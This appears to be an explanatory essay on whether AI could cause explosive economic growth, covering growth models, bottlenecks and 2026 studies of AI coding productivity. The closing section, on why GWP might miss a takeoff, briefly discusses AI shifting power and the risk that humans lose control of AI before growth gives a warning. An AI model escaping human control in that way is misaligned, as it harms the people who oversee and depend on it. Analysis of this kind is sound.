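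Eth and Davidson's later guess for the first doubling, one or two months, is similar, but their range for the research returns ratio allows very different outcomes. At the top of the range, B is 0.5, so Erdil's curve applies. On that curve, a first doubling in one to two months corresponds to a speed gap of roughly 70 to 140, and the blow-up comes after about three and a half to seven months. At the bottom of the range, B is −1 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so software becomes only 7 to 13 times more efficient in the first year.

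Confidence in the accelerating case has fallen somewhat since 2023, to roughly 50%, which is the chance MacAskill and Moorhouse give it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was still too weak, but their estimate is for AI that assists researchers, and the feedback could be stronger once AI replaces those researchers.

Even the fastest of these cases is a takeoff in software efficiency, which Erdil's equation doesn't measure. If software became a thousand times more efficient on the same chips, AI could do far more research, but GWP would double only once the results reached factories, building sites and hospitals.

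## What could stop faster AI progress from speeding up the economy?

More people used to produce more ideas, and the extra output from those ideas supported more people. Falling birth rates in richer countries broke this loop in the late nineteenth century. Tom Davidson argues in a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving that AI could restart it. If AI can do what workers do, a richer economy can build more AI systems, just as it builds more machines, and those systems can produce new ideas.

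Davidson asks whether this could cause explosive growth, which he defines as gross world product (GWP) growing more than 30% a year. Growth of 30% is roughly ten times the current rate and would double the world economy every 2.6 years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same threshold but measures growth from the highest GWP of any earlier year, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. In Erdil's growth equation, a speed gap of 60 is enough to pass 30% if people reinvest a quarter of output, because growth then starts at about 37% a year, but it starts below 10% if they reinvest a tenth.

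Erdil and Besiroglu derive explosive growth from standard economic models. In the simplest model, output is A·K^β, where A is technology and K is everything the economy can build, including AI workers. With Bloom and colleagues' research returns ratio of 0.32, growth accelerates if β is above 0.68, so doubling all the machines and AI workers has to raise output by only about 60%.

Their second model assumes no technological progress. They estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain, growth would reach 30% in an economy that saved a fifth of its output. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. If the true figure is ten times higher, the hardware would cost $150,000 per worker and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Falling hardware prices would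 offset that tenfold increase in about eight years, but the model also leaves out the cost of robots.

Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gives explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves think explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that any probability below 20% is unreasonably low. Economists in a survey that Davidson describes were far more sceptical. All of them gave a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention AI.

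Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and call each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The chance of explosive growth could still be only about half, because any one of the nine would be enough to prevent it. If they were independent, each would need only about a 7% chance of doing so.

### One slow task

Suppose the economy needs two tasks, and half the workforce does each. If a and b are the amounts of the two tasks, output Y is given by

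1/Y = ½·(1/a) + ½·(1/b)

At first a, b and Y all equal 1. Then AI takes over the first task.

| Amount of the first task (a) | Output if b stays at 1 | Output if everyone moves to the second task (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

AI that is a hundred times better at the first task produces only slightly more than AI that is ten times better. Amdahl's law also predicts the figures in the middle column for a program that spends half its time on steps that extra processors can't speed up.

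Erdil answered the reader who raised that law partly by saying that researchers can redesign programs to get around such limits. For example, they replaced recurrent neural networks with transformers, partly because training recurrent networks involves many steps that must happen in order, while transformers can do far more of the work in parallel. Changes like this shrink the slow part. If people have to do only a tenth of all tasks instead of half, the ceiling in the last column rises from 4 to 100.

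How much a slow task holds back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The example uses 0.5, and Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, based on US research on labour and capital. In a pessimistic case, with an elasticity of one third and a quarter of tasks left to people, output still rises eightfold. For growth to average 30% a year, this would have to happen within about eight years.

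Automation could also be too gradual. If output rose 10,000-fold at a steady rate over 80 years, it would grow only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth wouldn't be steady, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones that limit total output. The next table illustrates this with a new calculation, which assumes that AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year and can do unlimited amounts of them, and that people move to the remaining tasks.

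| Share of tasks people do at the start of the year | Growth in output that year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 8% | 31% |
| 4% | 78% |

Growth does become explosive, but only in the 93rd year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the whole process could take 30 to 40 years at most. If it took 40, growth would pass 30% in the 33rd year. Their reply therefore answers the claim that explosive growth will never come, but someone could accept the reply and still expect decades of ordinary growth first.

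### Experiments and chips

In AI research, the slow task may be running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A thousand AI researchers sharing the same computers might produce many more ideas but test few of them. Better researchers might be able to make up for fewer experiments, but it is unclear to what extent, because Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to estimate this and it was inconclusive.

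Some discoveries may also be useful only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case where AI ability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have such computers. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a smaller scale.

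Making more chips depends on labour as well as machines. In the Cobb–Douglas formula that Erdil used, with labour at a quarter of a factory's costs, a hundred times as many machines with the same workers would produce only 32 times as much. Adding AI labour to existing factories would help even less. With the same machines, ten times as much labour raises output only 1.8-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 3.2-fold. AI workers would therefore have to build new factories before they could increase chip production much.

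The supply of chips is already growing quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in AI computing capacity of about 3.3-fold a year. Three years at that rate would increase the 100 million to 3.6 billion, roughly the size of the human workforce. This is an upper limit because nobody has software that uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

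### Energy, land and time to build

Erdil and Besiroglu find plenty of room for growth on Earth. They estimate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses, and that cities cover only 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold even without using energy or land more efficiently. At 30% a year, that would take about 17 years. They also estimate that the laws of physics would allow computers on Earth to simulate 10^17 workers, or about ten million times the human population.

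These figures show where growth would have to stop, but not how quickly people could build the power stations and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu's best precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require twice China's best rate, but AI would help with the building. Erdil and Besiroglu don't think this is far enough outside past experience to rule out.

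However, China is an optimistic comparison, because it was catching up with richer countries and could buy machines they had already designed and tested. The world as a whole has no richer economy to buy from, so AI would have to design new equipment as well as build it.

### Laws, customers and habits

A task may continue at human speed because a law requires a doctor to approve an AI's diagnosis, or because a patient insists on seeing a human doctor. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would prefer humans to do 5% to 10% of today's tasks however well AI could do them, just as chess fans prefer to watch human players even though computers play better. Even then, with an elasticity of 0.5, output could rise 100-fold to 400-fold.

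Regulation could reserve more tasks for people or restrict the training of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because any country that abandoned them would gain so much. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Britain eventually repealed these laws. But AI regulation would mostly limit the use of AI at home, which is easier to enforce than stopping technology from spreading to other countries.

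Local opposition is already affecting data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. The $85 billion equals about 6% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent or plan to spend on capital projects from 2024 to 2026, so opposition hasn't stopped the boom.

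In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey is good evidence that adoption has been slow so far, but we can't infer from it how fast companies would adopt AI that could replace whole teams.

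### More code, but not much more software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks in 2026, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

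| Measure | Output after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing a finished program. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps, but no increase in their total use, judging by downloads and ratings in the first three months. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them.

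They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, well below the range Erdil and Besiroglu considered plausible. If this value applied to the whole economy and people still did a tenth of all tasks, the ceiling on output would fall from 100-fold to about 22-fold. That is still a large increase, so the low elasticity doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it makes the remaining human tasks more important. The estimate comes from a single industry, and the comparison isn't a true experiment because developers chose whether to use AI.

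An earlier study, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), found an even larger gap between how much code AI writes and how much output rises. It used a classifier to detect AI-written code in 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It found that AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6%.

A company can sometimes relieve a bottleneck by automating the next stage too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, across 196,212 pull requests. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with experience. The company came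 close to its target in April 2026.

By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers had begun to check more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Even so, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards. This supports Erdil's reply about redesigning the work, although some faults may take longer to appear. He and colleagues regard the company as an upper bound, because it paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged experiments. The gains were also concentrated in newer code and barely visible in older systems.

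### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Anthropic's figures on its own work show a similar pattern, with a smaller gain in model progress than in code output. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. But by METR's uncertain estimate, the models have improved only about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. These figures cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable.

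Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for research that keeps accelerating by itself is a 15% gain in productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their data, making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They also assume that research effort and efficiency both grow threefold a year. The loop therefore sustains itself if those 6.5 points raise research effort 2.7-fold, which works out to 15% per point.

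They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. They think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and faster work by researchers doesn't speed up the experiments that research also requires.

The threshold is less certain than the comparison of 15% with 9% suggests, because estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with research effort still tripling each year. Every result except the 15% is a new calculation.

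| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But if efficiency grew tenfold because developers put more effort into research, the threshold would be above 7%. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than threefold. The data are therefore only weak evidence that AI research isn't yet accelerating by itself.

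### What Erdil has said since 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for explosive growth is based on growth models and the cost of AI workers, and doesn't depend on AI improving a hundred times faster than civilisation. It is unclear whether Erdil stands by that comparison today. He still takes explosive growth seriously, but expects it later than many AI researchers do.

In a discussion published as *AI Timelines*, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 40 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely. Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 13 years, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work.

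In a podcast released a month earlier, he predicted that American growth would pass 5% a year around 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. This is 10 to 15 years after his date for remote work, so he seems to expect a long delay before automation transforms the economy. One reader's summary of his views gives two possible reasons. He doubts that better software alone can cause a singularity, and he expects machines to have difficulty with physical skills that people find easy.

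A critic of his later essay objected that it ignores the advantages of AI that is much faster and smarter than any person. If the smartest person alive were only as clever as today's average person, and everyone thought 50 times more slowly, we would surely invent things more slowly. By the same reasoning, AI that far surpassed us might find ways around obstacles that look fixed. This is a good argument against assuming today's bottlenecks are permanent, although even much smarter AI may still have to wait for factories to open.

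Erdil's later dates don't contradict his 2022 estimate of takeoff speed, since in his growth equation a later takeoff is a faster one.

### Why GWP might miss a takeoff

Someone tracking only gross world product (GWP) would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Yet world output grew by only about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, and didn't accelerate sharply until the following century.

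AI could also change who holds power before it changes growth. To raise GWP by much, it has to be cheap enough to replace millions of workers, and companies need time to reorganise around it. It may be useful for political or military purposes well before then. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive for ordinary office work, but a government could easily afford it. Governments might also keep their best systems secret instead of selling them, in which case the most capable AI would contribute little to measured output.

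A lag between AI progress and economic growth matters most to people who worry about losing control of AI, because the chance to prevent that could pass while growth still looks normal. If new systems arrive faster than companies can adopt the old ones, growth might even jump from 3% a year to 300% without a period around 30% to serve as a warning.

Errors in the statistics are a smaller problem. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. They also point out that an explosion in energy use, military strength or chip production would matter even if GWP did not reflect it. AI computing capacity is already growing about 3.3-fold a year, far above the 30% threshold.
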